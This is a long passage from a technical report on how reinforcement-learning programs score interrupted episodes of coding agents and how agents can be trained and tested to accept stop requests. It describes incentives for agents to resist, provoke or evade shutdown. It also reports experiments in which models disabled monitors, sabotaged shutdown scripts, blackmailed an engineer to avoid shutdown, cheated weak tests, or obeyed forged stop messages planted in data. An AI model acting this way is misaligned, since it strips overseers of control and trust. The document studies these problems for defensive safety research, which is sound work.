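The experiments compare masking with different alternatives, but much of their disagreement probably comes from what the interrupted episodes contain. When a tight limit stops good work, a zero is often wrong, so masking removes a misleading penalty. But masking removes a useful penalty if the limit is generous and mostly stops agents stuck in loops, because the zero is then usually right.

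Suppose the limit exists only to save computing time, and let g be the share of interrupted episodes that would have succeeded if they had continued. An interrupted episode should then have an average advantage of g − b, where b is the baseline. Zero scoring gives it −b, which is too low by g. Masking has the same effect as an advantage of 0, which is off by |g − b|. By this rough calculation, masking is closer to the correct value when g is more than half of b.

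The earlier made-up trial with limits between 50 and 200 turns is an example. In the table, the baseline is the average reward at each limit, and a success is any attempt that could succeed within 200 turns.

| Limit | g | b | Correct advantage | Error of zero scoring | Error of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 turns | 0.32 | 0.30 | +0.02 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 150 turns | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.36 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

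Masking is much more accurate than zero scoring at 50 turns but much less accurate at 150, which matches the direction of the mathematics results. Developers can estimate g by letting a sample of interrupted episodes continue under a higher limit. The calculation does not apply if the limit is a real budget, because 0 is then the correct reward.

The calculation also leaves out how the agent changes in response to masking. Zhou and colleagues' results show that this change can matter more than the accuracy of individual advantages. An agent that is rarely cut off at first may be cut off often after hundreds of updates, and the additional interrupted episodes may contain the failures that training should have discouraged.

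These experiments measured how well a model solved its tasks. None included stop requests, so they provide no direct evidence about whether masking affects an agent's willingness to stop when a person asks.

### When to mask

Masking is most useful for faults that are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If a server crashes at random, the agent can't change c, so removing the completion pressure does no harm. The average update has the same direction as under zero scoring but less noise. For example, if a fault interrupts one of eight attempts that would all have succeeded, masking it and computing the baseline from the other seven gives every attempt an advantage of 0, the same as without the fault.

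Masking also helps when every step carries the same small risk of a fault. In the earlier example with a 1% risk per step, scoring interrupted attempts as zero favoured the quick approach over the careful one. If we mask those attempts and compute the baseline from the rest, training favours the careful approach, because it compares only finished attempts.

Masking is safest when the fault occurs before the agent has done anything. *SWE-Master* masks episodes whose sandbox fails to start, but rejects masking for turn and time limits. For later faults, developers should first check whether the agent's own behaviour, such as heavy memory use, makes them more likely, because masking would remove the penalty for that behaviour.

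When the agent can affect a limit, computing the baseline before removing interrupted episodes helps keep interruptions from becoming common, but it still strongly reinforces a rare attempt that gets past the limit. Computing the baseline after removal avoids this, but it doesn't penalize the agent for running into the limit. Developers who worry about tampering with limits may still prefer to compute it after removal, provided they monitor the interruption rate closely.

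Episodes that people stop need separate treatment. If staff stop episodes at random as a drill, masking those episodes does not hide bad behaviour, but an agent that can ignore a request to stop may still learn to ignore it when its work is going well. If staff stop an episode because the agent did something harmful, the program should not simply discard it, because training would then never discourage the harmful action.

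### What to watch

Developers who mask episodes should track these figures throughout training:

- **Overall success.** This is the number of successes divided by all the episodes that started. If m rises while overall success stays flat or falls, the agent may be leaving its failures unfinished.
- **The interruption rate for each task.** If a limit stops every attempt at the slowest tasks, masking removes those tasks from training, and m no longer reflects them.
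- **The content of masked episodes.** A regular sample shows how many contain loops, how many contain working code and how many were close to finishing.
- **The number of completed attempts in each group.** A group with only one completed attempt teaches the agent nothing if the program computes the baseline after removal.

It is best to decide in advance at what interruption rate to stop masking, because recovery becomes harder as the rate rises. If limits stop 99% of the answers in a batch of 512, only about five remain for the model to learn from.

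## Giving interrupted episodes a score other than zero

Developers can keep interrupted episodes in the update instead of masking them, and change their reward, k. The completion pressure is m − k, so raising k weakens training's push against interruption. The table compares four choices of k for an agent whose completed episodes average 0.6.

| Score for an interrupted episode | k | Completion pressure (m − k) | Gain from getting past a limit that stops weak attempts |
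|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Flat partial credit | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Estimate of what the agent would have earned | About 0.6 | About 0 | About 0 |

The last column assumes that only 20% of the stopped attempts would have succeeded with more time, so getting past the limit is worth 0.2 − k. A flat credit of 0.3 is more than the agent can expect to earn by finishing, so training favours being stopped. An accurate estimate for these weak attempts would be 0.2 instead of 0.6, which keeps the gain near zero.

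### Penalties for running long

The *DAPO* recipe for mathematical reasoning includes a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit of 20,480 tokens. The first 16,384 tokens are free. After that, the program adds this amount to the reward:

length penalty = (16,384 − tokens) / 4,096

An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and loses 0.5. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. An answer cut off at the limit without a result counts as wrong and loses a further 1, for a total of −2. This equals −0.5 on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1. If m is 0.6 on that scale and few completed answers reach the penalty zone, the completion pressure at the limit is 1.1. Adding the penalty to a recipe that already masked cut-off answers raised the AIME 2024 score from 38% to 41%.

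Golubev and colleagues adapted this penalty to coding agents by counting turns instead of tokens. From the tenth turn onwards, they add:

length penalty = (10 − turns) / (maximum turns − 10)

In their second training stage, the maximum rose from 40 turns to 80, which made the penalty less steep. An episode of 45 turns lost 0.5, and a fix submitted at turn 25 earned 0.79, up from 0.5 in the first stage. The agent took more turns on average and submitted its work more often during the second stage, but the tasks and the context length had also changed.

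A length penalty gives the agent a reason to give up early. Under the second-stage rule, an agent that submits a useless answer before turn 10 earns 0, while an attempt that takes 45 turns and succeeds with probability p earns p − 0.5 on average. If the agent can recognise hard tasks at the start, it earns more by abandoning those it would solve less than half the time.

Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in *Arctic-SWE*. When the penalty depends on the share of the budget used, an episode that ends after two turns receives almost no penalty and can score better than a real attempt that fails after 100 turns. If the penalty grew evenly to −1 at turn 100, the two scores would be −0.02 and −1. Giving −1 to malformed commands and cut-off responses stops the agent from using them to avoid a larger penalty, but the agent can still submit an empty patch in the correct format on turn two.

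Their experiments also give a practical reason for caution. The table shows the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified over ten matching checkpoints.

| Length penalty | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9% |
| On input tokens and turns | 45.4% |
| On input tokens, output tokens and turns | 42.6% |

With length penalties, success peaked at 60.0% at update 250 but fell to 20.3% by update 350. When the penalty also covered output tokens, success was down to 8.4% at update 500. The cause is not clear from these figures, and ending episodes early to limit the penalty is only one possibility. Some length penalties work much better. An earlier configuration of *Arctic-SWE* penalised length and still reached 61.4% at update 500. FrogNano, another coding agent with 4 billion parameters, reached 61.5% with a penalty that applied only to successful episodes, so a quick failure scored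 no better than a slow one.

Scoring every interruption a flat −1 has a different side effect. Suppose one of eight attempts passes the tests, two submit fixes that fail, and a time limit stops the other five. The average reward is −0.5, so each failed fix has an advantage of +0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. Training then reinforces submitting wrong fixes because they score higher than running out of time. If the same −1 applied when a person stopped the agent, the completion pressure would be 1.6, nearly three times as strong as under zero scoring.

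### Partial credit for unfinished work

Partial credit rewards an interrupted agent for the work it has already done. Wang and colleagues built an evaluator that applies the task's usual scoring rule to whatever files remain after a timeout. It returns a score, a marker of whether the score is valid, and a reference to the version of the files it examined. The system deducts nothing for the timeout or the length of the episode.

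For projects built from written specifications, a separate model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scores the code using independently written tests. If the agent or another model criticises an earlier draft during the episode, that criticism applies only to that draft. The reward comes only from the designated final assessment.

When partial credit is based on the files an agent leaves, identical files earn the same reward whether the agent finished or ran out of time. An agent that got past the time limit would therefore gain only from what it improved in the extra time. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed, and a project passes 40% of them at the limit but would pass 55% after another half-hour. The extra half-hour would raise the agent's reward by 0.15 with partial credit, compared with 0.55 if interrupted episodes scored zero.

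Wang and colleagues used this scoring to train Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Over 48 updates, its pass rate rose from 52.5% to 58.5% on NL2RepoBench, a test of building software projects from specifications. Their comparisons varied how the system scheduled its processors and did not include a run that scored interrupted episodes as zero, so they do not show how much partial credit contributed.

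Evidence from smaller agents is similarly indirect. FrogNano gives partial credit when an episode runs out of budget after the agent has produced a correct fix. *Arctic-SWE* gives such episodes 0, and its 4-billion-parameter agent reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified before its developers improved the training tasks. The two programs differ in many other ways, but the *Arctic-SWE* result shows that an agent can do well without partial credit.

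Partial credit can encourage several unwanted habits:

- **Never submitting.** If unfinished work and submitted work earn the same score, the agent has no reason to stop, and it may use the whole budget on every task. The half credit that *SWE-Master* gives to working code in cut-off episodes avoids this, because submitting the same code would earn twice as much.
- **Doing the easy parts first.** An agent that expects a cut-off can gain by writing whatever passes tests soonest. Keeping the project in working order is useful, but the agent may also leave the difficult central component until last and never reach it.
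- **Satisfying weak tests.** Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 coding tasks that had passed a standard validation. In 30% of them, a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. Partial credit extends the same weakness to unfinished patches.

The evaluator needs its own tests, because relying on the agent's can give a project far too much credit. In one of Wang and colleagues' episodes, the agent ran 259 local tests, which passed with one skipped, but a separate check could not find several packages the specification required.

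A flat credit that ignores the quality of the work is riskier. The earlier agent's attempts are equally often promising, middling or poor, with success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%. If every interrupted attempt receives 0.3, letting the poor ones run into the limit raises the agent's average reward from 0.50 to 0.57 but lowers its success rate from 50% to 47%.

### Paying the agent what it expected to earn

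An interruption costs the agent nothing if its reward matches what it would have earned on average by continuing. Pardo and colleagues call their way of doing this partial-episode bootstrapping. To bootstrap, in reinforcement learning, is to use an estimate of future reward in place of the reward itself. After each step, the algorithm updates its estimate towards a target:

target at a true ending = r

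target otherwise, including at a cut-off = r + γ · v(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor and v(s′) the estimated value of the situation the agent has reached. The same rule works for any early stop that is not part of the task, including a person's decision to halt the episode.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small grid that has a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. The agent loses a point with each move, and training episodes last only three steps from random starting positions. An agent that treats cut-offs as true endings learns to head for the nearest goal. An agent that bootstraps at cut-offs learns to head for the more valuable goal, even from positions more than three steps away.

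A program that trains a language-model agent with a critic can use the critic's prediction at the cut-off in place of the missing final reward. Without discounting, the advantage of each action is then:

advantage = prediction at the cut-off − prediction before the action

In the earlier example, the critic's prediction had risen from 0.4 to 0.8 by the time a limit ended the episode, so scoring the episode zero gave the early actions −0.4 and the later ones −0.8. With bootstrapping, the early actions get +0.4, because they led the agent to the bug, and the later ones get 0.

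Armstrong's compensatory rewards reach the same total by a different route. When someone interrupts the agent, the program pays it the difference:

compensation = expected reward from continuing − expected reward after the interruption

If the interruption ends the episode and nothing else earns a reward, the compensation is the whole expected reward, 0.8 in this example. If the unfinished code already earns 0.3, the compensation is 0.5. Either way the agent receives 0.8 in total, the same amount that bootstrapping puts into the update.

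Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises this approach as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected before the interruption. He attributes the idea to Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper and traces it to Armstrong's earlier work on utility indifference, which aims to give an agent no preference about whether some event happens. His summary fits compensation better than it fits that paper's algorithms, which leave the rewards unchanged.

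Changing the reward is useful for language-model agents because it also works with policy gradients. Shutdowns end half of the warehouse robot's trips outside. If the robot still gets the reward of 1 that it would have earned on each interrupted trip, going straight outside averages 1. Disabling the off switch first earns only 0.9, so even a policy gradient trains the robot to leave the switch alone.

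As Yudkowsky points out, the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption. Even with better estimates, it would not cover an agent that foresees being switched off and resists because it needs to keep running to achieve some goal. An advanced agent that knew about the compensation code would also have no reason to want to keep it.

### When the estimate is wrong

If the estimate is too low, the agent still gains by avoiding interruption. If it is too high, the agent gains by being interrupted. The robot example shows both effects:

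| Payment at shutdown | Average for going straight outside | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Disabling the switch, for 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | Going straight outside |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | Going outside and provoking a shutdown, if it can |

Disabling the switch reduces the robot's score by 0.1, so a small underestimate is safe. The robot leaves the switch alone as long as the score for an interrupted episode exceeds 0.8. A coding agent that can ignore a stop request without a penalty has no such margin, so any underestimate pushes it towards carrying on.

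A critic that learns from interrupted episodes scored zero can easily underestimate how well an attempt would have done with more turns. At turn 95 of 100 in the earlier example, such a critic predicts 0.3, because half of the attempts run out of turns and score zero, while 60% of the others succeed. If the interrupted attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, their correct score is 0.6.

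Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping, which here means replacing those zeros with the critic's own predictions, needs reliable predictions, and that an agent with limited time may never explore far enough from a fixed starting point. They recommend varying the starting point. But a coding agent usually starts every episode with an untouched project, so if the limit is 100 turns, no training episode reaches turn 101. The critic's prediction at the limit then serves as its own target, and no real outcome ever corrects it.

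Developers can check the estimate by letting a random sample of episodes continue past the usual limit. Suppose the critic predicts an average of 0.35 at the limit for 200 such episodes, and 46 of them succeed. The true rate is about 0.23, with a standard error of 0.03, so the critic's average estimate is roughly 0.12 too high. Even when the average is accurate, the critic can make large errors in particular situations. If it overrates projects with many new files, the agent can get a higher score by creating files until time runs out than by finishing.

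Bootstrapping is also wrong when the limit is a real budget, because it would reward work done after the limit and teach the agent to overrun.

### Why group-relative methods cannot do this directly

GRPO has no critic to predict what an interrupted agent would have earned by continuing. Its group average is the same whether the interrupted attempt was one command away from a correct fix or stuck in a loop.

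A developer could give each interrupted attempt the average score of the completed ones. In the earlier group of eight with two interrupted attempts, the six completed ones average 0.67, so giving the other two 0.67 makes their advantage 0. If the developer doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, the result is identical to masking the two interrupted attempts and computing the baseline from the other six, and it has the same weakness.

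Telling good unfinished attempts from bad ones requires an additional estimate. A separate model could judge the unfinished work, or the program could save each interrupted episode and run several continuations to see how often they succeed. With four continuations, the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and running them may take more computing time than the limit saved.

### Pausing and resuming

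If the program can save an interrupted episode and continue it later, it does not need to estimate a score, because the agent finishes its work and earns the usual reward. As long as the pause does not change the chance of success, the agent gains nothing by avoiding it.

A complete save must include the text so far, the project files, any running commands and the state of the software that manages the agent. It should also include the probabilities that the model assigned to its past actions, which the training program needs to correct for changes in the model. The episode's clock has to stop during the pause. Otherwise, the agent loses working time and still has an incentive to avoid the interruption.

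Wang and colleagues' system cannot save a live episode, so it redirects the model calls when processors change roles. Switching processors from running episodes to training takes an average of 8.5 seconds, and switching them back takes 3.5 seconds. The system can also copy the model's stored working memory to the new machine to avoid processing the whole text again. This works well for planned changes, but it cannot recover an episode if the machine holding the files fails.

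Longer pauses create a different problem because training may update the model during them, so the stored working memory comes from older weights. Liu and colleagues found that, on texts of about 32,000 tokens, reusing memory that was ten updates old changed the model's predictions 5.7 times as much as ordinary rounding differences did. Their program therefore reprocesses the text after every update. Earlier work on PipelineRL, another training system, had found that reusing old memory did little harm, but it tested a different kind of model on single-turn reasoning.

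Reprocessing the text does not make the earlier actions newer. *Arctic-SWE* drops episodes more than eight updates old. At 11.6 minutes per update, a pause of about an hour and a half could alone make every attempt in the group reach that limit.

Developers who resume an episode also assume that nothing outside the sandbox has changed. After an hour's pause, a login may have expired or a remote server may have closed the connection, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. Developers can test for this by pausing and resuming a random sample of episodes and comparing their success rate with the rate for uninterrupted ones.

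### A rule for each kind of interruption

The right score depends mainly on whether the interruption belongs to the task and whether the agent's behaviour caused it.

| Interruption | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| A real budget that will also apply in use | Tell the agent the budget and score an overrun 0. Use a penalty only if overrunning is worse than failing. |
| A limit that exists only to save computing time | Grade the unfinished work with independent tests. If it cannot be graded, use a critic's estimate that has passed a check against continued episodes. |
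| A planned pause or change of machines | Resume the episode and give it the normal reward. |
| A random machine or grader fault | Retry. If that fails, mask the episode and compute the baseline from the others. |
| A fault that the agent's behaviour makes more likely | Score it 0, or grade the remaining work if the tests are reliable. Do not mask it or pay an estimate. |
| Malformed output | Score it no higher than an honest failure, and lower if the program penalises length. |
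| A halt because the agent did something harmful | Penalise the harmful action, whether or not anyone halted the episode. |
| A request to stop for any other reason | Give stopping its own reward, at least as high as the agent could expect from carrying on. |

Penalizing a harmful action only when someone halts the episode would reward the agent for avoiding the halt. Compensating the agent for the halt would be worse, because it would give the agent the reward it expected from the harmful action. If the log does not record why a person stopped an episode, developers should leave that episode out of training until someone has reviewed it.

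## Adding stop requests to training

A fair score for interrupted episodes removes a reason to resist being stopped, but an agent that never meets a stop request in training gets no practice in obeying one. Developers can provide that practice by having the training program send requests deliberately. The scoring then has to meet two requirements:

- Once a request arrives, complying earns more than carrying on, even if carrying on would finish the task.
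- Before a request arrives, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing it.

Let v be the reward the agent could expect at that moment if no request came. The training program then has to give the agent v for complying and less than v for carrying on. Armstrong's compensatory rewards provide the v for complying, but they are not enough if the agent can ignore the request, because ignoring it and finishing the work also earns v on average. The program therefore also needs to penalise ignoring the request.

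### Stops in one episode in twenty

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 on average, and the program sends a stop request at a random moment in 5% of episodes. When the request arrives, two thirds of attempts are going well and have an expected reward of 0.85, while the other third are failing and have an expected reward of 0.1. An agent that continues after a request scores 0, even if its code passes the tests. The table shows how much a stop changes the expected reward of an agent that complies.

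| Payment for complying | Attempt going well | Failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could have expected | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.6 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Always 0 | −0.85 | −0.1 |

Only the reward in the top row meets both requirements. Under it, the agent gets 0.85 or 0.1 for complying and 0 for carrying on, and a stop doesn't change its expected reward.

A flat reward of 0.6 for stopped episodes gives an agent a reason to provoke a stop when its attempt is failing, even though the reward looks fair in the log, where stopped episodes average 0.6 like all the others. On a failing attempt, the agent expects only 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.125 if it leaves stops to chance, and 0.6 if it can provoke one. It might do this by asking the user whether to cancel the task, or by doing something alarming. When the attempt is going well, the agent gains much less by preventing a stop, 0.05 × 0.25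 = 0.0125, because a request would rarely have come anyway.

If complying with a stop request gets a reward of 0, the same as carrying on, training gives the agent no incentive to comply. If the program also fails to detect one override in ten, carrying on with a good attempt gets an average reward of 0.085. Preventing a request is worth 0.0425 in reward on such an attempt.

Complying remains the better choice even if the program's estimate of v is poor. For example, if the program gives a reward of 0.7 for an attempt worth 0.85, complying still earns more as long as the program catches at least 18% of overrides. Before the request arrives, however, any underestimate makes it slightly worthwhile to prevent the request.

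If stop requests come at random times in randomly chosen episodes, the agent can hardly affect whether it receives one, except by finishing sooner. Training then does little to directly reinforce seeking or avoiding requests, even if the reward for stopped episodes is too high or too low. An error in that reward matters more if training also includes stops by people who react to the agent's behaviour, or if the agent learns that being stopped brings high or low reward and acts on this after training.

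### Rewarding the willingness to stop

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows both failures in a version of the off-switch gridworld where the agent can refuse a shutdown request. The agent gains by detouring to the button that disables the requests if the developer bans or penalises refusal, and by triggering requests on purpose if the developer rewards acceptance.

Hudson's solution is to make every action include a choice to accept or refuse any request that arrives during it. The reward is:

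reward = expected reward of the action if the agent refused requests + δ if it chose to accept

Because the agent loses no reward by refusing a request, disabling the requests only wastes steps. The small bonus δ makes accepting better than refusing. The agent gets this bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it can't gain more by provoking one. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses the action, and later rewards do not count towards that choice.

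In the gridworld, agents trained with this reward usually behaved as intended. Agents with an ordinary reward, agents with an extra reward for accepting, and agents forced to accept almost never did. In a separate fruit-picking experiment, an agent given a large reward for accepting came close to behaving as intended, but it often passed over ripe fruit to reach supervised unripe fruit, because picking the unripe fruit would trigger an update.

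Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using only the prompt. The models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1.0% of cases, although they still cheated about as often. This shows that the models could follow such a goal when given it, but not that training would instil it.

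To apply this reward in training, developers need to estimate what the agent would have earned by refusing a stop request. The program can estimate this by sometimes letting the agent continue after it has accepted a request. Disabling requests must also lower the agent's expected reward at least slightly, because the method does not discourage the agent from preventing requests when it loses nothing by doing so.

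### Training only the response to the request

There may be a simpler way to separate the two requirements for language-model agents. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cuts a recorded episode at a random point, inserts a stop request and records what the agent does next. The paper uses this only for evaluation, but a training program could do the same with its own finished episodes. It could sample eight responses to each request, score complying 1 and carrying on 0, and update only the actions that follow the request. If six responses comply and two carry on, each complying response has an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two has −1.73.

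The actions before the cut get no credit for a compliant response, so training does not directly reinforce provoking a request, even though complying earns a reward above v. The original episode keeps its normal reward. This adds little computation because the program generates only the response and can block any further work on the task, as Biyani and colleagues do. In the earlier example of 256,000 episodes, cutting 5% of them would provide 12,800 requests, far more than the few hundred from a rate of one in 1,000.

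This method does not discourage actions the agent takes before the request, such as starting a process that will keep running after the agent stops. An agent that seeks reward in general might also learn to expect a high score for being stopped. A reward close to v is therefore still more cautious.

The program has to judge compliance by what the agent does. In a set of runs where agents could not verify requests, Biyani and colleagues counted 502 responses that did not comply. In 77% of them, the agent continued the task without formally refusing or postponing the shutdown. A suitable training rule would require the agent to stop work on the task and end any background processes, but allow it to leave a short note on the state of the work.

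### Varying the requests

An agent trained on one wording may learn to obey only that wording. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models with six kinds of stop request, including a plain "stop now", a cancelled task and an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. On software tasks without verification, the models failed to comply in 0.9% of responses to the overseer's halt and 20.6% of responses to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget. The warning also told the agent to terminate immediately, but one model treated a warning of this kind as a reason to apply its fix quickly. An agent that has learned to hurry when it nears a limit might easily make the same mistake.

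Training also needs false requests, which the agent should ignore. Otherwise, anyone who can put text into a file or web page that the agent reads can halt it. Biyani and colleagues planted the overseer's message in data that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped. But on command-line tasks, Qwen also did not comply with 47.5% of genuine requests that it could not verify.

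When agents had a tool for checking a request's signature, Qwen's rate on those tasks fell to 11.7%, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 23.0% to 0%. In training, a program could reward the agent for stopping after a genuine request and for continuing after a forged one with the same wording. The agent would then have to learn to check the request's source.

Many interruptions are not final. According to *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces the web-agent test InterruptBench, users want to examine partial results, correct errors or revise their goals during long tasks. Handling these messages is still difficult for strong models. Training only on permanent stops could teach an agent to abandon its task whenever a user sends a message, so training should also include requests to pause and then resume, or to change course.

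No published experiment appears to train language-model agents on stop requests during real tasks and then test them on new kinds of request. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes several methods, such as practice with simulated overseers and human feedback on deference, but does not test them. Developers can collect this evidence by keeping some kinds of request out of training. For example, they might train on cancellations and direct stops, then test on budget warnings.

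### Making the agent neutral about episode length

The most developed experiments train agents to have no preference about how long an episode lasts. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) aim for an agent that has preferences only between episodes of the same length. They define an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. The agent should therefore pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

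They call their reward function Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times without being able to tell the repetitions apart. On repetition i, collecting a coin earns:

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of the length it chose. N is how many times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one on both of its first two attempts. On the third, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent can't alternate deliberately, because it doesn't remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally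 often and collects as much as possible in each.

In one gridworld, an episode lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and collect a coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and a coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

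In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. They trained networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 variants of grids not used in training. The DReST agents collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents did, by 11% with one training algorithm and 18% with another. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices helped prevent overfitting.

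The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports fine-tuning two language models, each with 8 billion parameters, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. The models were then tested on new kinds of task, followed by prompts in which they could give something up to make an early shutdown less likely. Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short or a long run, scoring 4 in the short one and 10 in the long one, and giving up 1 point would raise the chance of the long run to 90%. A neutral agent should refuse because it would score less at either length, even though its average score would rise from 7 to 8.4.

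| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

After training on choices between lengths, the models also became less willing to give something up for a better chance of a particular length, a choice they had not practised. Qwen still gave a probability of about 0.3 to doing so. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, training reduced how often a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%. These models chose from listed options, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a stop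 request in the middle of a long task.

### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. In a gridworld where pressing a button gives the agent time to collect more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could gain. A coding agent that could request a higher turn limit might request it only half the time, even when it needed the extra turns to fix the bug. Thornley and colleagues reply that the length is rarely known in real choices. They expect an agent facing uncertain lengths to act as though it could not change its chance of shutdown, instead of choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether such agents remain useful in the ordinary sense.

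Thorstad also points out that a request to stop gives the agent new information, namely that continuing may do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes may want to continue until someone asks it to stop. This is a reason to train on stop requests directly, because neutrality about episode length does not by itself teach the agent to obey them.

Hudson objects that a neutral agent gives too much weight to the chance of surviving a shutdown. Thornley separately proved that an agent with such preferences, under some further conditions, adds up its expected scores for each possible episode length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose one plan scores 4 if the shutdown works and 10 if it fails, while another scores 5 and 8. The agent prefers the first plan, with a total of 14 against 13, even if the shutdown fails only one time in a million.

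Another gap is that neutrality does not prevent an agent from creating sub-agents, as one reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes. The reply adds that exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide its sub-agents.

The reward may also be difficult to apply to coding, because developers would need to estimate the best possible score at each length. Thornley and colleagues found that exact estimates were unnecessary. When they left out the division by m, their agents still chose the less favoured length at least about 11% of the time, with one coin worth up to ten times the other. But an agent that needs 40 turns to fix a bug may have almost no chance of fixing it in five turns, so the best possible scores at those two lengths could differ by much more than a factor of ten.

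### Teaching the reasons for accepting oversight

Developers can't include every kind of stop in training, so it may be better to teach an agent why it should accept one. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that teaching a model reasons generalised better than showing it examples of correct behaviour (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, then trained it on several sets of example responses.

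| Training data | Size | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

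Training on the advice worked with far less data, although the advice resembled the test much less. In these conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude explained what to do and why. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the explanations was essential. Before training, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

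Training on stories and other documents also helped. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Developers could adapt the advice method to stop requests. A user might describe being told to halt a nearly finished software release, and the response could explain why the person in charge may know something the user does not. It is unknown whether this would make an agent stop in the middle of its own work, because none of the test dilemmas measured whether an agent obeyed an ordinary request to halt. They covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and some involved a threat of shutdown.

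The later reinforcement learning also used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it did not reward the model for ignoring people. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. If a training program gives a reward of 0 for complying with a stop request and 1 for finishing the task, every episode in which the agent ignores the request and succeeds will reward it for acting against the reasons it has learned for stopping.

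## Testing how a trained agent responds to being stopped

An agent can resist being stopped for reasons unrelated to how its training scored interrupted episodes. It may mistake a request to stop for an attack, or put the user's original task ahead of a later message. To attribute this resistance to zero scoring, a tester has to show that the agent avoids being stopped, and that it does so more than it did before training and more than an agent trained the same way but with a fair score for interruptions.

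Suppose an agent disobeys 2% of stop requests before reinforcement learning and 9% after a run with zero scoring. Training as a whole added seven percentage points. If the agent instead disobeys 8% after a matching run with a fair score, zero scoring accounts for only one of those seven points. A tester who knows only the 9% figure can't tell whether zero scoring contributed anything. Most published results include only this kind of single rate for a finished model.

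### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published the best-known experiment of this type in May 2025. A model solved a series of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. After the third problem, it received a message that the next request would shut down the machine. Its instructions were to allow the shutdown. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model successfully interfered with the shutdown.

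TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini resisted shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the shutdown every time. With so few runs, o3's true rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Resistance was more common when the instructions did not mention shutdown.

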